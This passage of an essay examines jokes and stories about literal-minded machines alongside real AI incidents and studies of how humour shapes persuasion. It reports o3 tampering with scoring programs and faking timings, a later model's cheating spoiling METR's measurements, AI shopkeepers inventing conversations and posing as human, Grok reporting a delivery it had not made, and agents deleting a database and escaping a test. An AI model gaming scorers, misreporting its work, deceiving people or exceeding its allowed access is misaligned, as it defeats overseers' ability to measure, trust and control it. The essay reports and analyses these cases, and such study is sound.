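For the third task, Choi and colleagues used 36 stories from the research on people. In one, somebody asks a worker to put "some paper" in the printer, and the loophole is to put in one sheet. The models that had hoarded the rings tended to choose loopholes here too. Their choices didn't consistently depend on whether the request came from the worker's boss or a subordinate, although people's choices do.

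A defender of the models could argue that they did nothing wrong. Whoever set up the system told them to hoard the rings, and a shop assistant whose manager tells her to be sparing with the free samples will also read "some" narrowly. Given two conflicting instructions, the models fully obeyed the one to hoard and met the other only in its literal wording. They still used a loophole, but their motive came from the instruction to hoard. The researchers also caution that a model's written reasoning may not show what actually produced its answer, and they take no position on whether it has beliefs.

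### What a model said when METR asked

In 2025, METR's researchers noticed some impossibly good scores while testing models on programming and AI research problems. They had already tried out the instructions on people, and they hadn't given the models a second goal that conflicted with the user's.

On one problem, o3, an OpenAI model released that April, had to write a program that would do a calculation as fast as possible. The scoring software worked out the right answer first and then timed the model's program. o3's program searched the computer's memory for that answer and returned it. It also interfered with the timing, so that it seemed to take almost no time. On another problem, o3 changed what "equal" meant, so that any answer would match the correct one. On a third, it replaced the scorer with a version that always gave full marks.

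This happened in 0.7 per cent of o3's runs on one large set of tasks. It was more than 43 times as common, or about 30 per cent, on a set of harder research problems, and o3 did it in every run on one of those problems. METR suggests that being able to read the whole scoring program may have made this more likely. The researchers think they may have missed many cases.

After o3 had produced its plan for the fast calculation, they asked it whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, the question Pinker and Loosemore had left open. It answered "no" ten times out of ten.

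On some other problems, o3 reliably answered that its plan was what the user wanted. But for the fast calculation, it could evidently identify what the user meant. Explicit instructions didn't help much either. On one task, the researchers added instructions such as not to cheat, but o3 still planned to cheat in most of its 20 attempts under each wording. When they presented the work as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, it planned to cheat in 14 of 20 attempts.

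METR also offers an innocent explanation. A model might treat a test as a game where finding odd solutions is part of the challenge, and the story about the scientists was contrived enough that o3 might have seen through it. People who tried the same problems had a financial incentive to score well, and METR knows of only one who cheated in this way, though people could also use simpler tricks, such as starting the clock late.

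METR's tests didn't reward o3 with points, so wanting points is a doubtful explanation for its cheating. Its makers had trained it by *reinforcement learning*, in which a system makes many attempts and the training strengthens whatever led to a high score. If tampering with a scorer sometimes worked during training, that would have been strengthened too. METR thinks the cheating was a habit that o3 brought to the tests. The kitchen robot works out its advantage afresh each evening, whereas o3 may have been repeating what had earned high scores in training.

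A year later, the problem had grown large enough to spoil a measurement. METR rates models by their *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. In June 2026 it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a new OpenAI model, and METR (2026) reported a higher rate of detected cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. R&D World gives the three estimates that resulted:

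| How METR counts the cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failure, which is its usual rule | About 11.3 hours |
| As if those attempts had never happened | 71 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the lowest would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic system, while the highest comes to nearly seven working weeks. Leaving the cheating out removed the data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative for METR. The 71-hour estimate has a confidence interval from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't regard any of the three estimates as robust.

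The family in the kitchen would have the same difficulty saying how good their robot was at washing up, because the answer depends on how one interprets the part about the shed.

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before it appeared, because METR had seen confidential information. It is unclear whether they would have approved a post with worse findings, though the one they did approve was unflattering.

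### A score for genies

METR's problems come with a scorer, which the model tampers with. Most requests people make of an AI agent have no scorer, only a person who judges the result. For these, Schneier and Raghavan proposed a "Genie coefficient" in July 2026, which would measure how far what an AI did is from what its user reasonably meant. The name is a pun on the Gini coefficient, economists' measure of income inequality.

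They want to count two kinds of failure separately. In the first, which they name after Dionysus, the god who granted King Midas his golden touch, the agent gets the wrong thing. Asked to deal with spam calls, it might change the user's phone number. In the second, the agent gets exactly the right thing but does great damage along the way, like the golem of Prague. Asked to buy a concert ticket, it might rent thousands of computers and pose as millions of buyers, so that its user reaches the front of the queue and other people can't.

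Testers would measure this by giving agents realistic tasks in a sealed copy of a real system, with real tools they could misuse. Each task would contain a tempting shortcut that a reasonable person would reject, and some tasks would be impossible to do honestly. Testers could also make the same request in settings where the sensible response differs, just as the eggplant is a bad answer in a kitchen but a good one in a biochemistry laboratory. People would have to judge the results.

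Schneier and Raghavan would weight each failure by the harm it causes. Suppose that in every thousand tasks, one agent wastes £5 on each of 20, while another fails only once but empties a £10,000 savings account. The second agent fails one-twentieth as often but loses 100 times as much money. They would also score how much useful work an agent does, because otherwise it could earn a perfect mark by refusing every task or asking endless questions.

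They would test each model inside different *harnesses*, the ordinary software that connects a model to tools and controls how freely it can use them. That could show which restrictions actually prevent damage. The difference between model and harness also matters to the old dispute, because Pinker's engineers can change the harness even if they don't know how to change what the model pursues.

One reader of the essay objected that a permissive test was like leaving a toddler in a room with a loaded gun in a safe and waiting for the bang, and doubted that the test environment would contain the system. In July 2026, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test of their hacking abilities and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Another reader argued that tests can cover only a tiny part of what such a system might do, and that the system may recognise when it is being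 tested.

The sharpest disagreement was about blame. Schneier and Raghavan suggest that users should be responsible for what they plainly meant by a request, and that if the AI violates the reasonable meaning, that should count as the AI's misbehaviour. One reader replied that a builder who knowingly uses steel that often fails isn't excused because he never meant the bridge to collapse. The reader has a point, at least about people who know the risk, and Schneier and Raghavan don't explain in their essay how an AI could be held responsible for anything.

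The Genie coefficient is also harder to measure than the Gini coefficient its name echoes, because it starts from what a reasonable person would have meant rather than from incomes, which somebody can count. Reasonable people differ, and Schneier and Raghavan admit that misunderstandings become more likely as two people differ more in age, culture and background. A panel of judges in one country might therefore fail an agent that a panel elsewhere would pass.

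Some of the parts already exist. The essay mentions benchmarks for reward hacking by coding agents and for erratic behaviour by customer-service agents, and a test in which AIs under pressure used tools that their instructions had forbidden. According to the essay, nothing had yet combined them.

### How much of the joke fits

Of the comic machines' failures, escalation best matches how current AI agents behave. Schneier and Raghavan report that when the programmer Simon Willison asked Anthropic's Fable to track down a stray scroll bar on a web page, it opened browsers, wrote its own screenshot software, built a separate page to reproduce the fault and set up a local web server to collect measurements. It did find the fault. Douglas Adams's drinks machine went about making tea in much the same way. In both cases, whether the escalation is a problem depends on what else needed the resources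 at the time.

Deadpan carries over to real AI systems better than one might expect. In the program that took the answer from the scorer, o3 left comments describing the code as an "ultra-fast solution" and, beside the line that returned the stolen answer, "shortcut path – nothing else to do". But o3 could say at once whether it had done what was meant, while Hymie wouldn't know how to answer if someone asked him that about Smart's orders.

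That makes literal compliance the most misleading part of the pattern. The comic machine usually goes wrong because it fails to identify what people mean, whereas the large models in these experiments mostly identified it correctly. Judging by the rings and the scoring programs, they look more like the servant who seeks loopholes. But that servant benefits from his misreadings, and o3's sometimes benefited nobody. On one programming task, it often wrote code to read stored answers that weren't there. This is closer to Lazy Jack, who does each day what would have worked the day before.

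The comic machine is also wrong nearly every time, because the story needs it to be. An error rate of 0.7 per cent would be too low for a comedy. But a fault that rare is harder to live with, since somebody who has watched an agent do a job properly a hundred times is unlikely to check the next one.

Comedy always lets the audience see the mistake. METR's staff could often spot the cheating because o3 described it so openly, but in other cases they had to know the task well and read the code closely. METR warns that punishing a model in training whenever a monitor catches it cheating also rewards any cheating the monitor misses, and it would rather developers fix the scoring program. The loophole-seeker's master has the same problem when he punishes only what he notices. METR says testers would need to look more carefully if models stopped cheating so blatantly.

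## How jokes entered the debate about AI risk

Long before METR caught o3 tampering with its scorers, researchers were telling each other stories about programs that cheated on tests. Most of the stories spread by word of mouth, because a program that cheats usually looks like a bug to fix rather than a result to publish. In 2018 Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune, Dusan Misevic and dozens of colleagues wrote many of them down in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. Researchers in their field breed programs and simulated creatures by making random changes, keeping whatever scores best and repeating the process.

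In one story, creatures bred for speed grew very tall and fell over instead of learning to walk, which covered the ground quickly. In another, a program playing noughts and crosses on an unlimited board made moves enormously far away. Its opponents ran out of memory trying to represent the board, crashed, and lost.

The same year, Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, put a list of specification gaming examples online and invited people to add to it. By 2020 it had about 60 entries, including the boat that circled instead of racing. One contributor tried to teach a robot vacuum cleaner to go fast without hitting its bumper sensors. It learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers at the back.

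### What a beginner could learn from an empty list

One of Lehman's stories resembles the Son of Anton joke and appeared in print before the joke aired on television. GenProg, which repairs faulty software by trying out changes, had to fix a program that sorted numbers. The researchers' test checked whether the numbers came out in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which contains nothing out of order.

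A reader with no training can see from this that the test measured something narrower than the job, and that a search for high scores found the difference without malice or cunning. The reader can even work out a fix, which is to check that the output contains the same numbers as the input.

The joke doesn't show how often this happens. Lehman and his colleagues collected surprises rather than a sample of ordinary runs, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from their stories. The collection also includes only tricks that someone noticed. o3 cheated even though it could identify what METR wanted, but a reader of the GenProg story might reasonably conclude that a machine with more understanding would behave better, because GenProg had no information about what sorting was for.

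Janelle Shane, who writes the blog *AI Weirdness*, argued in her popular book *You Look Like a Thing and I Love You* (2019) that the danger of AI was that it wasn't smart enough, rather than too smart. The title is a chat-up line generated by a neural network. She estimated that the AI of the day had roughly the brainpower of a worm. Her advice was sensible for the systems she was describing, but somebody who still relied on it in 2026 would be looking for the wrong kind of mistake.

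### What a player could learn from making paperclips

Nate Soares's audience had to follow some arithmetic in his talk about Mickey's broom, but anyone who can click can play *Universal Paperclips*, a browser game that the designer Frank Lantz released in October 2017. Lantz took the idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2003 imagined a superintelligence whose main goal is to make paperclips, and which turns the Earth and then much of space into paperclip factories.

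The player is the machine, and makes one paperclip with each press of a button. Selling paperclips pays for wire and better equipment. As production grows, the machine's human owners give it more "trust", which the player spends on processors and memory. The player can earn more trust by curing cancer and male baldness. Then the player releases a fleet of hypnotic drones, and the figures for money and customers disappear from the screen. In the rest of the game, the player uses up the planet and the universe. At the end, the player can take apart the machine's own equipment to make the last few paperclips.

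The game teaches two things that are hard to convey in a lecture. Even a machine with a trivial goal benefits from money, computing power and freedom from interference, because these help with almost any goal. Its good deeds also don't reveal its goal, since the cure for cancer and the drones serve the same purpose. Players learn this by acting as the machine, and they may be partway through the next stage before they wonder what happened to the people.

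The game leaves out how hard any of this would be. The player buys a world-changing technology with a click, and nobody tests the machine, argues with it or tries to unplug it. The game also doesn't explain how a machine would come to have such a goal. The motive comes from the player, a human being who knows what paperclips are for and carries on because the number is going up.

### Claude runs a shop

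Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a shop that Claude Sonnet 3.7, one of Anthropic's AI models, ran in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The model was called Claudius and was told to make a profit and avoid bankruptcy. It could search the web, set prices and chat with customers. People from Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI systems, did the physical work.

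Claudius lost money. A customer offered it $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that it could have bought online for $15, and it said it would keep the request in mind. Somebody asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, so Claudius stocked metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. It also gave Anthropic employees a 25 per cent discount. One of them pointed out that employees made up about 99 per cent of its customers. Claudius praised the observation and said it would end the discounts, but resumed them within days.

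On 31 March it invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee. It also claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address. The next morning it promised to deliver orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that it had no body, it tried to send a string of emails to Anthropic's security staff. Then it noticed the date and falsely claimed that somebody had altered it to think it was human as an April Fool's joke.

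This is good comedy, but it isn't literal compliance. The kitchen robot follows its order and ignores what the people around it want, whereas Claudius neglected its order to make a profit because it tried so hard to please whoever was talking to it. Anthropic suspected that Claudius's training as a helpful assistant caused this.

The press enjoyed the experiment. Al-Sibai, writing for the website Futurism, called the results "nothing short of hilarious" and took them as proof of how bad AI is at managing things. Willison, in his blog note *Project Vend*, filed the experiment under "what could possibly go wrong?" Anthropic made jokes too, but it thought better tools and models could fix most of the mistakes, and that AI middle managers were therefore plausible before long. It also warned that if many businesses relied on similar models, they might all go wrong at once.

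Anthropic was partly right about the tools. By its second report on *Project Vend*, published in December 2025, newer versions of Claude were running vending machines in three cities and rarely had a week with a loss. The company gave much of the credit to making Claudius check prices and delivery times before it promised anything. It gave less to Seymour Cash, a second AI it had appointed chief executive. Cash approved requests to go easy on customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Some nights the two AIs exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. They also nearly signed a contract to fix the price of onions in advance, which American law has forbidden since 1958.

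Anthropic then handed a machine over to the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal*. *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (Stern, 2025) reports that the machine lost hundreds of dollars. It gave away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 that somebody had persuaded it to buy for marketing, and it ordered a live fish. NextDraft's *Bottom of the News* quoted Stern's summary, which ends with "Profits collapsed. Newsroom morale soared." According to FlowingData, a blog about statistics, one journalist told Claudius that it was breaking a plainly fake company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, and when he demanded that it stop charging for goods, it cut every price to zero.

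The AI Incident Database, a public record of harm done by AI systems, lists the same events as an incident. Its entry covers the zero prices, the unsuitable purchases and the losses, and includes the newspaper's story, which opens with a mock CV for the bankrupt shopkeeper. FlowingData found the affair a little less amusing because it assumed Anthropic had known what would happen. That suspicion is fair, since Anthropic had invited the reporters to look for weaknesses and got a lot of friendly publicity when they found some.

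### A robot that passes the butter

Andon Labs took its next test from a joke in a 2014 episode of *Rick and Morty*. Rick builds a small robot at the breakfast table. The robot asks what its purpose is, and says "Oh my god" when he tells it that it passes butter.

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) put language models in control of a wheeled robot with a camera and a tray. It tested six models on an errand, both as a whole and in five separate parts, and gave each model five attempts at every task. For comparison, three people steered the same robot with the same controls, without knowing the tasks or the layout in advance.

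| Task | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Find the parcels by the door | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which one holds the butter | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that the user has left his desk | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until he has taken the butter | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in short stages | 60% | 100% |
| The whole errand | 40% | 100% |

The best model overall, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 40 per cent, compared with 95 per cent for people. Each task was attempted only five times, so one lucky run adds 20 percentage points to a score, and the researchers attributed the 60 per cent for route planning to luck. The social failures seem less likely to be due to chance, because every model made them. Grok 4 reported that it had delivered the butter and drove off to its charger six seconds later, apparently still carrying it.

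Gemini was also the only model to recognise the joke. Once, when told to pass the butter, it answered with the robot's lines from the cartoon and offered to help with something else instead of doing the task, so a more literal machine would have served the user better.

The episode that became famous happened in an early trial, not in the test itself. The robot's battery was running down and its charger was broken, but Claude Sonnet 3.5 kept receiving the order to dock. It filled pages with mock error messages, a therapy session for the robot, and a musical about docking to the tune of "Memory" from *Cats*. The researchers were worried at first, but couldn't get newer models to do the same. Claude Sonnet 4 only used more capital letters and emojis after each failure.

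TechCrunch's *AI researchers ’embodied’ an LLM into a robot* (2025) said that "once again, hilarity ensued" and compared the monologue to Robin Williams. Tom's Guide's *Office robot fails a simple task* did the same. eWeek's *When Robots Panic* (2025) opens by saying that a robot told to pass the butter panicked about death and staged a musical instead. This combines two separate events, since the model that wrote the musical was trying to recharge and wasn't one of the six that took the butter test.

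The more worrying results are harder to joke about. When the researchers told models that the robot was running out of power and asked about a colleague's desk, Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture of an open laptop, possibly without understanding that the screen was confidential. GPT-5 refused to share what was on the screen but gave directions to the laptop. Robots also drove down the stairs. DIGITIMES, a trade paper, reported these incidents in a serious tone.

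### Laughter in the press room

The best-known laugh in the debate came from the White House on 30 March 2023. The day before, *Time* had published an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky arguing that if anyone built a superhuman AI under conditions like those at the time, everyone on Earth would most likely die.

The American Presidency Project, an archive at the University of California, has the transcript. Just before Peter Doocy of Fox News asked about AI, another reporter had introduced a baseball question by saying it wasn't a life-or-death matter, and Karine Jean-Pierre, the press secretary, had laughed and agreed. Doocy asked whether the government would regulate AI, as a thousand experts had demanded in an open letter. Nobody laughed as Jean-Pierre gave a plain answer about the administration's blueprint for an AI bill of rights and the work under way across government.

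Doocy then said that an expert at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expected that, without an indefinite pause, "literally everyone on Earth will die". He asked, "Would you agree that does not sound good?" The transcript marks laughter, and Jean-Pierre, also laughing, remarked on his delivery. Doocy said that it sounded crazy, "but is it?", and she again referred him to the process. He asked whether the President was worried that AI could become self-aware. She said that the administration took the matter very seriously, then got another laugh by saying that he had described the risks in a very dramatic way. When he asked what could be more dramatic than everyone dying, people laughed again, and she thanked him for the drama and moved on.

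The transcript doesn't prove that officials thought extinction was a joke, though people who worry about AI often cite this scene as evidence that they did. Doocy's line is a deadpan understatement, and people who had just heard a joke about life and death might laugh at it whatever they thought of AI. But the laughter did let Jean-Pierre avoid the question. She had a serious answer about the letter, and when Doocy raised the prediction that everyone would die, she complimented his timing and gave the same answer.

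In *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks*, a report for The Independent, Asher (2023) wrongly dates the briefing to a Friday instead of a Thursday. The report begins with the second question, so readers saw the laughter without the plain exchange that came before it.

### Paperclips as a punchline

Bostrom needed a trivial goal for his argument, which also makes his example easy to mock. Steven Pinker includes a universe full of paperclips among the scenarios he considers self-refuting, alongside the flooded town and the dopamine drip, and hardly needs to argue against it. People who take the danger seriously joke about paperclips too. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2023 that an Anthropic employee had sent OpenAI's offices thousands of paperclips shaped like OpenAI's logo.

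Yudkowsky has complained that the paperclip example misleads even people who don't laugh at it. They picture a factory owner who asked for too many paperclips, as in a story about a wish that goes wrong. Yudkowsky was more worried that training would leave a machine with a goal nobody had asked for.

He had discussed the laughter in two blog posts of September 2007, *Stranger Than History* and *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*. People call a claim absurd when it is very unlike anything they are used to, and they treat this as a sign that it is false. This rule works well enough while the world stays the same, but it works badly for predictions about new technology, where the familiar cases may no longer apply. He listed true things that would have sounded ridiculous in 1901, such as an absolute speed limit built into nature and a worldwide network of billions of adding machines.

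An obvious objection is that he picked his examples with hindsight, and that most things that sounded ridiculous in 1901 were ridiculous. Suppose that 1 per cent of absurd-sounding predictions come true, compared with 40 per cent of ordinary ones. Absurdity is then strong evidence that a prediction is false, and somebody who laughs at every absurd-sounding one will be right 99 times out of 100. But a 1 per cent chance that everyone dies would still justify a good deal of effort to prevent it. Somebody who laughs may be making a sound first guess about the odds, but they are ignoring the stakes, and the laugh usually ends the conversation before anyone has examined the reasons for that particular prediction.

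### The complaint that fiction made the danger credible

In *Orga is not Mecha* (2023), Teresa Heffernan argues that the fear of rogue machines comes from fiction that scientists read too literally, and her first piece of evidence is a comic novel.

In Samuel Butler's satire *Erewhon* (1872), a nation fears that machines will evolve and take over, so it destroys every invention of the previous 271 years. The citizens argue for several years about whether to spare a kind of mangle, a device for wringing out laundry. Butler later said he was showing how a bad analogy can sound convincing. In 1951 the computing pioneer Alan Turing wrote that machines would probably outstrip human powers and that we should expect them to take control "in the way that is mentioned in Samuel Butler's 'Erewhon'". Heffernan argues that Turing took the satire literally and missed Butler's point, and that later researchers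 built a theory of extinction on this mistake.

She also thinks the fear is convenient, because an industry that uses vast resources and harms society and the climate can avoid blame by worrying in public about autonomous machines. Among sincere believers, she calls the fear an unconscious displacement of guilt. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made a similar suggestion in 2017 about Elon Musk's version of the paperclip story, in which a machine built to pick strawberries covers the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang thought technologists found the story believable because they already worked for companies that behaved that way.

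Heffernan is right that a story isn't evidence, and some people who warn about AI agree with her. AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk to beginners, recommends treating the stories of Midas and the sorcerer's apprentice as illustrations rather than arguments. It adds that some dangerous scenarios would make dull films.

But where an idea came from doesn't settle whether it is true. In the passage she quotes, Turing also gives his own reasons: machines wouldn't die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. These reasons may be poor, but they don't depend on Butler. Wiener drew on Samuel's draughts program as well as the story of the monkey's paw. By the time Heffernan was writing, Lehman and Krakovna had collected dozens of cases in which a program met its stated goal in a way its makers didn't want. This evidence comes from real programs rather than fiction, though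 it doesn't show that a machine will wipe anyone out.

The charge of displacement is harder to answer because it concerns the motives of the people giving the warning, which are hard to test. They could have bad motives and still be right. The charge also fits some of them poorly, such as Yudkowsky, who was asking for the industry to be shut down.

The two complaints about laughter and fiction can both be true, of different people. An engineer might read *Erewhon* as a forecast, and a press secretary might mistake a serious warning about machines for fiction.

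### What audiences took away

There is very little evidence about what ordinary people learned about AI from these jokes. No published survey or interview study seems to have asked readers of Shane's book, players of *Universal Paperclips* or readers of the vending-machine stories what they understood about AI before and afterwards. The number of people who enjoyed a story doesn't show what they learned from it, because they may have dismissed it as only a joke and kept their existing views. Psychologists call this *message discounting*.

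The remaining evidence is anecdotal. In July 2025 somebody posted *Project Vend* (2025) to a forum for American academic librarians under a title promising that "hilarity (?) ensues". The question mark may signal doubt about whether the story was funny. Anthropic noticed that its own staff, who had seen more of Claudius's failures than anyone, gradually stopped playing tricks on it, and that an AI running a small business in the office had come to seem surprisingly normal. But people can get used to a fault without understanding it, and Anthropic employees are hardly a lay audience.

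In Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), Axel Backlund, one of the founders of Andon Labs, says that people who hear only about the failures miss the message that these systems "are actually quite capable". He has an interest in promoting that message, but the record of Project Vend supports him to some extent, since the comic story of Claudius in a blazer got far more attention than the profit Claudius made.

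### Whether 2026 was less funny

As a sequel to Project Vend, Andon Labs opened a proper shop, Andon Market, in San Francisco in April 2026 and put an AI called Luna, which runs on Claude, in charge. The company gave Luna $100,000 and a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. Luna hired two people, whom Andon Labs formally employs, and didn't always tell applicants that it was an AI. One applicant apologised for not being able to see Luna's face because Luna's camera seemed to be off. According to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg story, Luna replied that the applicant was absolutely right, and that it was an AI and had no face.

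Observer reported that the shop cost about $14,300 a month to run and took in between $6,000 and $8,000. In Stockholm, a sister AI called Mona ran a café and ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When it suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, the staff explained that they would explode. Mona also posed as a human employee when applying for an alcohol licence.

In August Luna, an AI store manager, fired a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reported that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written. A forgetful manager is a stock comic figure, but here a person lost a job. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sounded tired of the story. He called the shop a marketing tool with no other clear purpose, and admitted that he was helping to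 market it by writing about it. The headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes a store with no customers, nothing useful and money running out fast.

Other incidents that year had victims who had never agreed to take part. In *AIs as Modern Genies*, Raghavan and Schneier (2026) describe an agent that ran into a problem during a routine task in April and deleted a company's database and all its backups. The incident closely resembles the Son of Anton joke, but they treat it seriously. They are equally serious about the OpenAI model that broke out of its test in July and into another company's systems. Their third case, which would suit a sitcom, is an agent that got its user into a full gym class by cancelling other people's bookings. They compare all three to the story of King Midas.

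The coverage seems to have divided according to who got hurt, much as benign violation theory would predict. Reporters still joked about a shop that lost its backers' money, though they were getting bored with it, and nobody in these accounts laughed about the database. This pattern rests on a handful of articles by writers with different jobs. Raghavan and Schneier were writing for *Lawfare*, a publication on law and national security, and would probably have been just as serious about the tungsten cubes. Nobody appears to have counted how many stories about AI failures were funny in 2025 and in 2026.

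## What experiments show about humour, learning and persuasion

For decades, communication researchers have tested whether funny messages teach or persuade people better than serious ones, mostly using jokes about health, politics and the climate. The results still bear on how people might respond to a story about an AI in a blue blazer, whether they learn from it, dismiss it, or conclude that the danger is smaller than they had thought.

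### Understanding a joke and dismissing it

*All Joking Aside* (Nabi, Moyer-Gusé and Byrne, 2007) tested funny messages about social issues and found that people paid close attention to them but also tended to dismiss them as jokes that weren't meant to change their minds. This contradicts an old theory that funny advertisements work by distraction, because people who are laughing have less attention left for finding fault.

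This is message discounting, and it can happen even when people understand the message fully. A viewer of *Silicon Valley* may explain exactly why deleting the code gets rid of the bugs, but when a friend asks whether a real AI might do that, he may answer that it's a sitcom. He would get full marks on a comprehension test, so to detect the discounting, a researcher would also have to ask whether the scene had changed what he expects of real machines.

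Nabi and her colleagues also saw signs of a delayed effect. Psychologists had long suspected that people sometimes remember a message for longer than they remember their reason for ignoring it, and they call the result a *sleeper effect*. Suppose a viewer rates how likely an AI is to ruin a job by taking its orders literally, and starts at 4 out of 10. A serious article moves him to 7, but he forgets some of it and is back at 6 a month later. If a sitcom makes the same point instead, he dismisses it as a joke and moves only to 4.5. A month later he remembers the scene but not why he ignored it, so he also ends up at 6.

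Pooled results from experiments on other reasons for doubt, such as an untrustworthy source, suggest that people become more persuaded over time if both the arguments and the reason for doubt made a strong impression at first. The increase was larger when people were able and willing to think about the message, and when they heard the message before learning the reason for doubt.

The timing works against sitcoms, since viewers know they are watching a comedy before anyone speaks. It suits a deadpan news report better, because a reader may be several paragraphs into Claudius's accounts before deciding it is all a joke.

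For humour in particular, though, a meta-analysis by Walter, Cody and colleagues (2018), *A Priest, a Rabbi, and a Minister Walk into a Bar*, statistically combined the results of 89 studies and found no support for a sleeper effect. There is therefore little evidence that audiences who laughed at Son of Anton in 2019 took the point later.

### More knowledge than persuasion

The same meta-analysis gives the best estimate of how much humour achieves overall. It reports each effect as a correlation, *r*, which is 0 if humour makes no difference and 1 if it fully accounts for the outcome. The last column converts *r* into the chance that a random person who got the funny version of a message would score higher than a random person who didn't, assuming the two groups are equally large and scores in each follow a bell curve.

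| What researchers measured | *r* | Funny version wins, out of 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion overall | 0.13 | 57 |
| Knowledge | 0.23 | 63 |
| Attitudes | 0.12 | 57 |
| Intention to act | 0.09 | 55 |

Chance alone would give 50, so humour helps a little. Its effect on knowledge is about twice its effect on attitudes. This is consistent with audiences often taking in a joke's content and then discounting it, but doesn't prove that they do, because the studies that measure knowledge may use different jokes and different people from those that measure attitudes.

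Walter and colleagues also found that humour persuades best at a moderate strength. Humour related to the subject worked better on people already highly involved in it. The story of GenProg's empty list fits both conditions, because the joke is about the test and the researchers who passed it around cared a great deal about tests. A newspaper reader who has never written a program has less reason to think it through.

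An average over 89 studies can also hide large differences between people. The University of Miami's *Understanding the many uses of humor* (2026) describes two studies, which included a survey and experiments, in which Nick Carcioppolo and his students sorted audiences into groups that were more or less open to humorous messages. They concluded that whether humour works depends on the audience. If that holds for jokes about AI, the same clip could teach one viewer something and have no effect on another.

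There is also little research on the questions that matter most here. *The Effects of Humor in the Media* (Miczo and Zhao, 2026), a review that has not yet been peer-reviewed, covers 34 experiments published between 2008 and 2025, excluding those on advertising. Seven tested satire, seven tested humour that disparages somebody, and only three tested jokes about science. Most measured attitudes or feelings, and few measured knowledge. Ten didn't check whether people had found the material funny or felt any better for it, so a failed joke in one of those could be mistaken for evidence that humour doesn't work.

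### Whether laughter makes a danger look smaller

A joke can also do harm if people accept its message but take the danger less seriously. Moyer-Gusé, Mahood and Brookes (2011), in *Entertainment-Education in the Context of Humor*, studied a television comedy storyline about an unintended pregnancy. When the jokes were about the pregnancy itself, viewers considered its consequences less serious.

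A later experiment had the opposite result. In it, 161 women watched a funny storyline about unprotected sex, the same storyline with the humour edited out, or an unrelated one. The humour made an unintended pregnancy seem more serious and made the women less inclined to have unprotected sex. Perhaps the content of the jokes explains the difference, since a joke can play down a pregnancy or dwell on how badly somebody's life has gone wrong.

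The pattern in public service announcements is closer to the first result. Researchers paired funny and serious announcements on the same social issue, and people judged the issue less important to solve after watching the funny one. In a graduate thesis on similar advertisements, people liked funnier ones more and found better-liked ones more persuasive, so a very funny advertisement might make up for the seriousness it lost. The thesis recommends humour mainly because people share funny advertisements, which then reach a larger audience.

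That result is hard to reconcile with Walter and colleagues' finding that very strong humour persuades less well. Both could be right if advertisements are rarely funny enough for more humour to make them less persuasive, but neither shows that this is the case.

*Health message outcomes of humor appeals* (2026), a systematic review, found that humour influences attitudes and behaviour. It says that humour seems particularly useful for people who lack the motivation or ability to follow a health message, and for easing distress about an illness or its treatment. But it advises against using humour for severe or high-risk conditions, and with some audiences, such as young people and parents.

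A warning about AI could fit both descriptions. Most people have no reason to study how training scores work, so a joke may be the only way to reach them. But if the warning is about losing control of a powerful system, the risk is severe. Easing distress helps people who are too frightened to see a doctor, but it is a disadvantage when people aren't worried enough.

A joke might make a failure seem both more likely and less serious. Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that an AI agent will wreck his company's files, and rates the harm at 100. His expected loss is 1. After watching a comedy in which such accidents happen easily, he raises the chance to 5 per cent, but he also comes to see the accident as silly and lowers the harm to 10. His expected loss is now 0.5, so he worries half as much even though he has learned something about how AI fails. A questionnaire that covered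 only his overall worry, or only the chance of an accident, would miss part of this change.

### Fear against humour

Two experiments on climate change come closest to testing a thriller against a comedy. In the first, reported in *Pathways of influence in emotional appeals* (Skurka, Niederdeppe and colleagues, 2018), young adults watched one of four videos: one meant to frighten them about climate change, one with jokes about it, one that only gave information, and a control video.

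Both the frightening video and the funny one made viewers more willing to take part in climate activism than the control did, but only the frightening one directly increased how risky they thought climate change was.

Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues (2022), in *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults*, repeated an earlier experiment with the same videos and questions and a similar group of people, and registered their plan in advance. Neither the frightening video nor the funny one had its earlier effect on viewers as a whole. The funny video again made climate change seem riskier to viewers aged 18 to just under 22, but not to older ones.

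The researchers considered several explanations, including that messages about a fast-changing issue are hard to test. Information in a video that was new to young people one year may be familiar to them a few years later. The first result may also have been partly luck. Whatever the explanation, these experiments don't show that fear works better than humour.

In another experiment on the environment, however, parodies strengthened people's belief in climate change and increased the risk they saw in it. So a general advantage of frightening films over funny ones can't explain why *WarGames* alarmed a president.

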